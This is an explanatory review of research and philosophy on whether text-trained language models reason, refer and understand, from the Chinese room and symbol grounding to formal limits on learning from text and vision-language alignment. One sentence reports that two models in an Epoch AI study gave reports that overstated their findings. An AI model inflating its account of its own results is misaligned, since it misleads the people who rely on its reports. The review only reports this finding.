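Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it or to edit one as instructed. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completes an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

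One would expect this pattern if the models had learned definitions as text, because the web has many pages that define ABAB and far fewer that explain how to repair a particular line. But applying a concept can also be harder than defining it. A writer who knows what a rhyme scheme is may still fail to find a word that rhymes, fits the metre and makes sense. The model's inconsistency is stronger evidence, because it used a word and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. These scores, like those for ciphers and base 9, come from an earlier generation of models.

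People often do the opposite, applying rules they can't explain. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) replies to linguists who fault models for being unable to draw a grammatical tree for a difficult sentence. His five-year-old can't do that either, but uses language very well. "What counts is use!" he writes. By this standard, a model can be competent without being able to explain a rule, as long as it can apply it. That defends models against the linguists' objection but makes potemkins look worse.

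### People also reason better about familiar things

How well people reason depends on what they are reasoning about. In an experiment by Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, people must turn over the A and the 7, but most miss the 7. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be adults, though the logic is the same. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable.

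Millière and Buckner describe work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that found the same effects in language models. The models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge, and made similar errors when it didn't. They were also less confident on problems that took people longer.

These results show that a drop in performance on unfamiliar content doesn't prove that a model can't reason, since people's performance drops too. The drop still matters, because a person who misses the 7 can usually follow an explanation and then apply the rule to new cards, whereas eight worked examples did little to help most models that subtracted the small kiwis. Researchers also need to compare people and models on each test separately. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that a change of names would not throw a schoolchild who understood mathematics, but testing this requires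 giving children the same questions.

### Results that no corpus contained

Research problems avoid some of these difficulties. If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have memorised the solution.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as exactly solving a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

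The same month, Chandra and colleagues (2026) published *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions, so the model was not reciting an answer key on those problems.

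Neither result fits the claim that apparent reasoning will collapse away from the training data, unless the claim covers only problems very distant from that data. Someone could call the proof interpolation because it combines techniques from earlier papers, but most proofs do that. Interpolation would then include much of what mathematicians are admired for, so calling it shallow would be unjustified.

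Another study from that month shows that this ability is uneven. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) asked models to invent a method of training AI and compared the results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their findings. Within months, the problem was contaminated. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and their improvement is hard to interpret because they had already been exposed to the human method.

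According to Lin, AI systems that search for new results do best when each attempt can be scored against explicit criteria, and worse when the criteria are ambiguous or disputed. This may explain part of the contrast. A proof checker can test every step quickly and definitively, while a training method can be scored only by running an experiment, and someone first has to decide which experiment is worth the money. But Epoch AI tested only one problem, and used different models from the one that proved the conjecture, so its results can't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of task.

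The successes are also weaker evidence about reading than about AI, because the systems were trained on problems with checkable answers as well as on text. Researchers would have to compare them with their base models to find out what reading alone contributed, and even a base model's failure wouldn't prove that it had learned nothing relevant from text. Lupyan reports preliminary tests in which base models could write implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write meaningless or ungrammatical ones. The ability seemed to appear after further training on a small set of instructions and answers that included no judgements about grammar. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models English grammar from scratch. It more likely helped them use what they had already learned from text, though whether the same is true of proving theorems is an open question.

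## Whether words learned only from words can have meaning

A model that proves theorems might still produce words with no meaning beyond what readers find in them. Three well-known arguments for this conclusion start from the fact that a computer receives only the forms of words, such as their spelling and order, and not the things the words are about.

### The Chinese room

Roger Schank's programs of the 1970s answered questions about short stories. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer that he didn't. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this position "strong AI" and argued against it.

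He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't tell from Japanese, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in return for the shapes he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the shapes he hands back the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument from here is short:

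1. By following the rules, he does everything that a computer running the program does.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

In Searle's terms, manipulating symbols by their shape involves syntax (form) but no semantics (meaning).

If Searle's argument works against Schank's rule-based programs, it works against neural networks too. Some critics suggested a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. A language model's calculations are mostly multiplications and additions, which a person could do by hand with enough paper and time.

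According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would it. But that inference isn't valid in general, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, but the whole man weighs much more. Searle adds that the Chinese-processing part of the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", and nothing about hamburgers, but this is the point his critics dispute. He accuses them in turn of assuming that the system understands because it gives the right answers. Both sides have a point, and the thought experiment is better evidence that an intuition is widespread than that it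 is correct.

The "robot reply" adds a camera and mechanical arms to the computer. Searle says this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He still holds that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine, and he allows that something made of other materials might think too if it had the brain's causal powers.

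### The dictionary

Ten years later, Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, tried to explain what the man in the room is missing. An English speaker who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese looks up one string of unknown characters and finds another. Harnad considers this difficult but not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. Someone who had to learn Chinese this way as a first language would have no such help and could never get off what he calls the merry-go-round. His argument has these steps:

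1. A purely symbolic system handles symbols only by their shape.
2. Within it, each symbol leads only to other symbols.
3. Nobody can learn what a symbol means from other symbols unless some of those already have meaning.
4. Therefore the system's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, like the words in a book.

Harnad goes beyond Searle by identifying what is missing. He argues that some symbols must connect to things without going through other symbols, and he proposes perception as the connection. To learn "horse", a system would need sensory copies of the shapes that horses present and a detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" would then name whatever the detector picks out. The system could learn many other words from descriptions, so if it could recognise horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" from a sentence describing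 a zebra as a striped horse.

Searle's point about the robot counts against this remedy, since a camera only gives a computer more numbers. Harnad himself grants that a sensory copy of a horse no more means a horse than a photograph does. He relies instead on the causal connection between horses, the system's sensors and its past dealings with horses. But if meaning depends on a causal connection, it's not obvious that the connection must go through the system's own sensors, since testimony is a causal connection too.

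Harnad's argument was about symbolic programs, and he thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the detectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that his problem also arises for language models. The vectors in a language model are less arbitrary than the letters of "dog", because training places words with similar uses close together. But a vector's position relates it only to other vectors, just as Harnad's symbols are related only to other symbols.

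### The octopus

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it finds statistical patterns in the messages and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

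As Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, explain, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of possible expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. E × I contains every possible pairing of the two, and M contains only the pairings that hold. For example, "It's freezing in here" might go with the intent that someone close the window. The argument is then:

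1. Meaning relates expressions to intents, which are not themselves part of the text.
2. The octopus, like a model trained only on text, receives only the expressions.
3. A learner can't discover a relation from one side of it.
4. Therefore neither the octopus nor the model can learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's argument goes beyond Harnad's by covering a learner that finds its own patterns instead of following rules people have written. They also predict that the lack of meaning will show when, for example, A asks how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about an approaching bear, because the octopus won't have a useful answer. Searle made no such prediction, since the man in his room answers perfectly.

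Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that, contrary to the prediction, language models often answer such questions plausibly. Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson had already suggested that a model might learn from the web how to fend off a bear with a stick. Sugawara and Tsugita add that failure would prove little, because people can also fail to give convincing answers. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, A may never notice the switch. Better chatbots then can't refute the thought experiment, but no conversation could reveal what the octopus lacks either. The argument then depends entirely on its definition of meaning and its claim about what text leaves out.

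### From "only form" to "no meaning"

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that arguments of this type need an extra premise, that syntax alone can't produce semantics. Without that premise, we can't conclude anything about meaning from the fact that a model's training task concerns only form, but the premise is already most of what the arguments are meant to prove. Bender and Koller's conclusion similarly depends on their definition of meaning. If meaning is partly a matter of speakers' intents, a system that receives no intents receives no meaning, but anyone who defines meaning differently can reject the conclusion.

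"Only form" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the training text or what training produces. Othello-GPT trained only on lists of moves, yet its internal activity tracked the state of a board. A critic can reply that this activity represents a board only because researchers interpret it that way. The dispute is then about what makes an internal state represent something, which the form of the training data doesn't settle.

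People wrote the texts in a corpus to mean something, so a corpus is also more than a collection of shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it as bearing the world's imprint. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. Words for closely related things tend to appear close together, and words that frequently occur together often do so because of how the world is. The patterns in a text therefore carry information about the world, much as smoke carries information about fire. The connection is indirect, as is most people's connection to enriched uranium. They have never been near any, but they can talk about it because they have heard of it from others.

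This objection refutes the idea that a text-trained model has no connection to the world. It also weakens the claim that text shows only one side of the relation between expressions and intents. Intents influence what people write, so a learner may be able to infer them from the text, though how far it can do so is partly a mathematical question. But the objection doesn't show that the model's own words mean anything. Smoke carries information about fire without being a statement about it, and the messages on the octopus's cable also came from people who meant what they wrote. A defender of the model has to explain what else a word needs to have meaning and how a model's words could have it.

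### Inherited reference

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of use that goes back to an original naming. Speakers further along the chain can refer to that person even if they are ignorant or badly mistaken about them. Someone who thinks Valentina Tereshkova was an American pilot still has a belief about Tereshkova, though a false one. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this theory to language models, as Millière and Buckner discuss in their survey. The words in a corpus already belong to such chains, or, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts it, they have "natural histories of referential use". If a model counts as part of the linguistic community, its word "Tereshkova" refers to her no matter how little the model represents about her. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts for the same reason.

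In Kripke's chain, however, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around this. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build models to continue the patterns of past use. Pepp drops the requirement, citing children and people who refer to something involuntarily, and allows that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

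Both proposals make reference easy. If repetition is enough, a parrot that has learned "Tereshkova" may refer to her too, and we learn little about what a machine gains by processing the web. The theory also works best for names and for natural kinds such as gold, and it's less clear what chain of use would give "although" its meaning. Finally, a model inherits a word's history only if it produces the same word, but its tokens don't always match words.

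Some researchers deny that text-trained models refer to anything. Søgaard lists Baggio and Murphy, in a 2024 paper, among those who hold that models learn how words relate to one another but not what those words refer to.

### Models as libraries

Harnad used books as his example of symbols whose meaning comes from people. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept the comparison between books and language models but see no reason to call the models' output meaningless. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, a language model is a cultural technology like a library, and its output is meaningful because it derives from text that people wrote.

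Unlike a library or a photocopier, however, a language model mostly generates sentences that no person has written. Lederman and Mahowald answer that these sentences can still have derived meaning, because the model takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on what made that text intelligible.

New names are harder to explain. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts. No earlier speaker used those names for those parts, so no chain of use connects them, and naming something seems to require an intention to refer to it. Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. This solves the problem but gives up much of the original comparison with a library, since people don't explain libraries by attributing intentions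 to them. Pepp instead proposes a more basic capacity to have a particular object in mind, which a model might gain by processing its inputs and its own output. Mallory accepts that the output is literally meaningless and treats reading it as a kind of make-believe from which people can still learn.

### Meaning from other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that concepts such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" get their meaning from their roles among other concepts. People understand both, though "justice" has no clear object in the world and no perpetual motion machine exists, so Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" can infer that it would need no fuel and that physicists would doubt an inventor who claimed to have built one. Text contains a great deal of evidence about these roles because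 people use the concepts when they write.

The case is strongest for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it allows, such as from "it's cold and wet" to "it's wet". Coelho Mollo and Millière, who otherwise reject this approach, accept that a model might learn all there is to learn about what such words mean. "Perpetual motion machine" is a less convincing example, because its parts refer to things that exist, machines and motion.

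Millière and Buckner list several problems with the view that a concept's meaning comes from its role in a network of concepts. One is holism. If meaning depends on the whole network, any change to the network threatens to change every meaning in it. Two models with slightly different training would then mean different things by "water", and so would most pairs of people. It's also hard to see how roles alone determine when a sentence is true. Finally, it's unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferences, since inferences, unlike correlations, can be right or wrong.

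The last difficulty is that Ned Block, who developed the theory in the 1980s, included perception and action in a concept's role. The role of "rain" would include seeing rain through the window and reaching for an umbrella. A model trained on text has only the part of this role that connects words to words.

### Feedback as a source of meaning

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a system trained on text could represent the world. They first set aside other things that researchers call grounding, such as links from a word to an image, to other words or to a database. These links connect one representation to another but don't explain what connects either of them to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only the connection to the world matters here, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

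Their own solution has two conditions, taken from theories of how brains represent things. An internal state must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. That function comes from a history of selection, as it does for the frog's cell for detecting flies.

A corpus shaped by the world can satisfy the information condition. The function condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects internal states for predicting words, and a wrong prediction is an error about a text rather than about the world. Feedback on factual accuracy introduces a different standard. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more true statements and fewer false ones. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

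Suppose a model sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. The judges choose Canberra because it is the capital, and training strengthens the internal states that carried this information. A fact about Australia now explains why the model keeps those states, so if they later contribute to a wrong answer, they misrepresent Australia. This doesn't require the model to be very accurate, just as the frog's cell still has the function of detecting flies when it fires at a bee.

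On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, has visual input, but its training rewarded only correct matches. A language model doesn't gain new meanings just because it sends commands to a robot's separate control system. In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière view newer robot models more favourably, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and movement with success at a task. In these models, the body helps because it is part of the process that selects internal states.

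The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor final stage of training should produce meaning when pretraining produces most of a model's impressive abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning has nothing to do with how impressive it is, since a simple animal can have meaningful internal states and a complex system may have none. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough for meaning in limited domains, such as Othello, where tracking the situation is an efficient way to predict the text.

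A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. In the Canberra example, their belief is correct, so we can't tell from the training history whether the selected states have the function of tracking Australia or of tracking the judges' opinions about it. Training would strengthen a state that matched a false opinion in the same way, which weakens the reply that the opinions matter only as a route to the facts. The argument is stronger where something other than opinion determines which answer is right.

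The account also applies very widely. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asks how a language model differs from an automatic controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, since people also adjust the controller's internal states until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this comparison, because they claim only that a model's internal states can have content. They say that having such states doesn't entail having a mind or understanding language.

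### Text-trained models and chatbots

If reference comes from feedback, a chatbot trained with feedback might refer to things while its base model does not. Søgaard compares the main positions on each kind of system separately. In the table, "relations" means how words' meanings are connected, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, and "reference" means the connection between words and things.

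| Position | Model trained only on text | Chatbot trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | Neither | Neither |
| Relations only | Relations | Relations |
| Internal map | Relations, and reference through a structure that matches the world | The same |
| Chain of use | Relations, and reference inherited from people | The same |
| Feedback | Relations | Relations and reference |
| Combined | Relations, and reference through both a map and a chain | The same |

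Søgaard defends the combined position, arguing that models must learn at least the relations between words because their weights have no room to memorise every inference they make. The argument that they also have an internal map rests on work in translation. Researchers have extracted a bilingual dictionary by lining up the word vectors of two languages, using only the similarity between the two arrangements and no translated examples. Søgaard takes this as evidence that models learn more than relations within one language.

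Søgaard calls the result "weak" reference because it matches one representation with another and not with the world itself. Someone also has to make the match, because a model may not use a structure as a map even if it could serve as one. Gaber and colleagues' networks, for example, learned two copies of English with similar structures but failed to connect them.

Søgaard argues against the feedback position by imagining a text-trained model so good that feedback changes none of its weights. The model before feedback and the chatbot after it are then identical, yet the feedback position implies that only the chatbot's words refer to things. Søgaard finds this absurd, particularly since engineers constantly copy models. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical systems can differ in this way. They say that a network whose random starting weights happened to match a trained model's would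 have no meaningful states, because nothing selected them.

On this view, meaning depends on history, much as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. The history of a copied model includes the original's training. But if two systems can give the same answers to every question while only one of them means anything, then meaning in this sense can't explain why one model is more useful or reliable than another. Søgaard's own view doesn't make everything depend on history, because it lets different words get their reference in different ways. Colour words might depend mainly on an internal map, and proper names on a chain of use.

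None of these theories of meaning requires conscious experience, but some theories of understanding do, including Searle's later view. Harnad has similarly contrasted inert words on a page with consciously meaningful words in people's heads. Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, needn't make experience a separate requirement. Emma Borg argues that a model's sentences can have meaning through deference to the linguistic community, even though the model lacks conscious understanding. In one survey, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Anyone who accepts that consensus and thinks understanding requires experience should conclude that these models probably don't understand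 what they write, even if their words refer to things.

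## How much about the world can be recovered from text alone

How much a reader could find out about coconuts depends on how much information text contains. A theory of what makes "coconut" refer to coconuts doesn't settle that question. Researchers have approached it in two ways, by proving limits on what a perfect reader could work out and by measuring what existing models have picked up.

### Learning from assertions

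Programmers often put tests into their code, such as the line "assert x == 3", which stops a program unless x equals 3. Since programmers want their programs to run, most assertions in published code are true. A learner could therefore find out which expressions have the same value by reading code without running it. Ordinary prose contains similar clues, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a perfect learner with unlimited text could recover from such clues.

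In their model, the learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives a true answer. After a finite number of queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. Using only these representations, a second program must be able to determine whether two expressions have the same value in any context that allows both. The goal is modest because the learner has to recover sameness of meaning but doesn't need to find out what the expressions stand for.

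The learner can always succeed if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" has the value 8 in every sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does, which is "8". It represents "2+6" by the position of "8" in the list. The same search for "5+3" stops at the same position, so both expressions get the same representation. Every search ends because the learner will eventually reach the expression itself.

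Merrill and colleagues then describe a family of languages for which no learner can succeed. Each language has its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Its programs check whether some number n is less than M, and the learner has to work out when this check has the same value as "True". Suppose the learner tests 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and each is less than M. It has to stop at some point, and these results would be the same whether M were infinite or 1,000,001. It therefore produces the same representation in both cases, and must be wrong in one of them. More tests would not help, because M could still be finite but larger than every number tested.

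Strong transparency matters because an answer in one context then holds in all of them. Without it, the learner may need answers from infinitely many contexts. But expressions whose values vary with context aren't always a problem. A learner that knows M can do the task easily, and if n can't exceed a million, it can find M with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The proof depends on the range being unlimited and the learner being allowed no errors. Someone who watched the programs run without being told M would also fail, since they too would see only finitely many results, so the theorem is as much about finite evidence as about text. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

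### What an utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, study what speakers mean on particular occasions. They borrow an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a co-worker. The utterance, U, is the word "Slab!" The intended meaning, M, is that the co-worker should bring a slab. The context, C, is everything else the two share, including the building site and whatever they said earlier.

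Cheng and Cotterell measure a listener's uncertainty about M in bits. The uncertainty that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the average uncertainty of someone who has only the utterance. H(M | U, C) is the part that remains even with the context. I(M; C | U) is the part that only the context resolves. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first part is usually small, because people generally understand each other.

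This uncertainty limits how often anyone can identify the meaning from the utterance alone. If there are k possible meanings and p is the probability of choosing the right one, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty about whether the choice is right. Since p appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

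With ten possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty, the denominator is log₂ 9, or about 3.17. An accuracy of 90% is impossible, because h(0.9) is about 0.47 and the right side is only 0.83. The two sides are equal at p = 0.865, where h(p) is about 0.57, so accuracy can't exceed about 86%.

The best achievable accuracy may be much lower than 86%, which a listener can reach only if one meaning has that probability and the other nine are equally likely. If two meanings are equally likely and the other eight are impossible, the uncertainty is still one bit, but the best achievable accuracy is 50%.

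The input text limits what any language model can recover about the world, because the model computes its internal activity from that text. Suppose one builder shouts "Slab!" to ask for a slab and another shouts it to warn that one is falling. If the word is the model's only input, its activity is the same in both cases, so no probe of that activity could tell the two cases apart, however much training the model has had.

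### Missing pronouns and colour names

Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin to test the limit on what can be recovered from text alone. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun if the situation makes it clear. After dinner with a friend, someone can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and the friend will understand that "you" is meant. The data came from 904,996 short television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The researchers sampled 50,000 subtitles and trained probes to identify the pronoun, out of 12 possibilities, from the internal activity of six models. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text.

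A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there, and otherwise guesses "I", is right 85% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell calculate a maximum accuracy of 93% or 94% (their figure and text differ slightly). The models did barely better than the simple rule, and those trained on images had no clear advantage.

The ceiling may be unreachable, so the gap between it and the models doesn't show that the models missed available clues. The ceiling may also be too low. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, and they seem to have calculated the ceiling from these. That would leave out clues in the rest of the sentence, such as a verb that people rarely use about themselves.

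Their second test used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips, for example as "Darkish red", and a listener who sees the same chips picks it out. The researchers trained probes to work out the chip's colour from a model's activity after it had processed the description, without information about the other chips. With a fairly generous margin of error, the ceiling was 70%, and every model stayed below it. Speakers don't need to name an exact shade, because "red" is enough if the other chips are blue and green. As in the Mandarin test, the ceiling is an estimate. It came from a classifier that used the models' own activity, and a better classifier might have found more information in the descriptions.

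### From single utterances to whole documents

The theorem is correct, but it shows less about learning from text than the paper's title suggests. It sets a limit on what anyone can recover from a particular input, whatever they have learned before. A person who found "Have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper would face the same limit, despite a lifetime of seeing and touching things.

Language models also rarely process an utterance on its own. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, and a long document contains a lot of such context. If a novel describes two friends finishing dinner before one of them asks about chewing gum, the text makes the missing pronoun clear. When a model processes the whole chapter, much of the context becomes part of its input, so less uncertainty remains and the ceiling rises. Writers also tend to spell out more than people do when talking face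 to face, because they know their readers can't see what they see. Television subtitles are an especially hard case because the viewer can see who is speaking to whom.

Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that added context could help, but leave deriving limits for that case to later work. They tested models with 2 to 14 billion weights and think it plausible that larger ones would come closer to the ceiling. Their tests measure only what a probe can read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses.

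However, some context never gets into any text, and people may repeatedly leave out the same things because everyone can see them. The theorem doesn't show how much these omissions matter for learning about the world. To find out, researchers have compared what models learn from text with what other models learn from pictures and what people learn through their bodies.

### Matching words to pictures

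A language model places words with similar uses close together, and a vision model trained only on pictures might similarly place cats closer to kittens than to trucks. If the two arrangements are similar enough, a program could match words to pictures without labelled examples, much as researchers have matched words between languages. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that this sometimes works. Schnaus and colleagues used only the distances within each arrangement to sort pictures into ten named categories. Their program was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

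Ramidi and Scharp's explanation is that the world shapes pictures as well as text. Hikers write about mountains and trails together, and their photographs show them together too. They argue that the octopus on the cable could use this similarity if it had a camera, matching its pictures to the islanders' words and eventually working out what a coconut looks like without having seen one. This is a good reply to the claim that text contains nothing about how things look. But the octopus still needs the camera, so the example shows that text has a useful structure, not that text alone reveals what the structure describes.

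In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the bolder Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same statistical model of reality as they improve. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the arrangements are similar but reject the idea that they reveal reality's fundamental structure. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. The similarity may instead come from how people experience and depict things.

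Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. They then calculated

overlap = number of items on both lists / 10

and averaged over all the pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with much larger collections. The overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures but only 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept much stronger agreement in the large collections.

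In a small collection, both models may pick the same car because there are few others. With millions to choose from, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened each model's list of closest matches to 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the overlap between the lists stayed stable. So text and pictures lead to similar broad categories but different arrangements within them. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail is not the only cause of the difference.

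Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that larger models won't remove the difference between text and vision models, because text and pictures contain different information. They tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. Countries are hard to photograph, so pictures are the poorer source here. Gideoni and colleagues also prove that if two models have different analogies, no linear map can match all their concepts exactly. But an approximate match can still be useful, as it was for sorting pictures into ten categories.

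Koepke and colleagues also found that the best recent language models no longer matched vision models more closely than earlier ones did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to poor captions. With detailed descriptions written by people, a language model's score on a test of general knowledge correlated with its overlap with a vision model at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. The best overlap was above 0.3, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, they used ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, a setup that Koepke and colleagues had shown measures only broad agreement. The result therefore supports the claim that better language models share more broad categories with vision models, but it doesn't show that the finer differences disappear.

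Captions also affect which language model appears to match vision best. Each caption mentions only some of what is in a picture, and some models are more sensitive than others to what the writer happened to mention. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, corrected for this by using several captions for each scene. Before the correction, a sentence model with 22 million weights matched a vision model better than any of the language models with 7 billion. After it, the small model fell behind one family of language models on a set of video clips.

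### Smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings from earlier studies. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling. Five concerned movements of different body parts.

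People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. They counted the scales on which they found no good evidence that the model's agreement was lower. Of the four models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been pretrained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also been trained on images.

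| Models | Other scales | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (GPT-3.5, PaLM) | 6 of 14 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Text and images (GPT-4, Gemini) | 10 of 14 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 10 |

The text-only models never reached the human standard for the senses or movement, though this doesn't mean they had no information about them. Their ratings were generally closer to people's for the senses than for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because people seldom describe their movements in words. A sentence about the smell of a rose is much easier to find than one about what the torso does when someone picks it.

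The low scores might also reflect difficulty with the rating task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training the models on some of the human ratings. This training may have taught the models something new about the senses or helped them use information they already had.

Even the spelling of a word may carry sensory associations. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used a model's learned word representations to predict sensory ratings for made-up words, and compared the predictions with how often people chose those words for each sense. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste. For smell it was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

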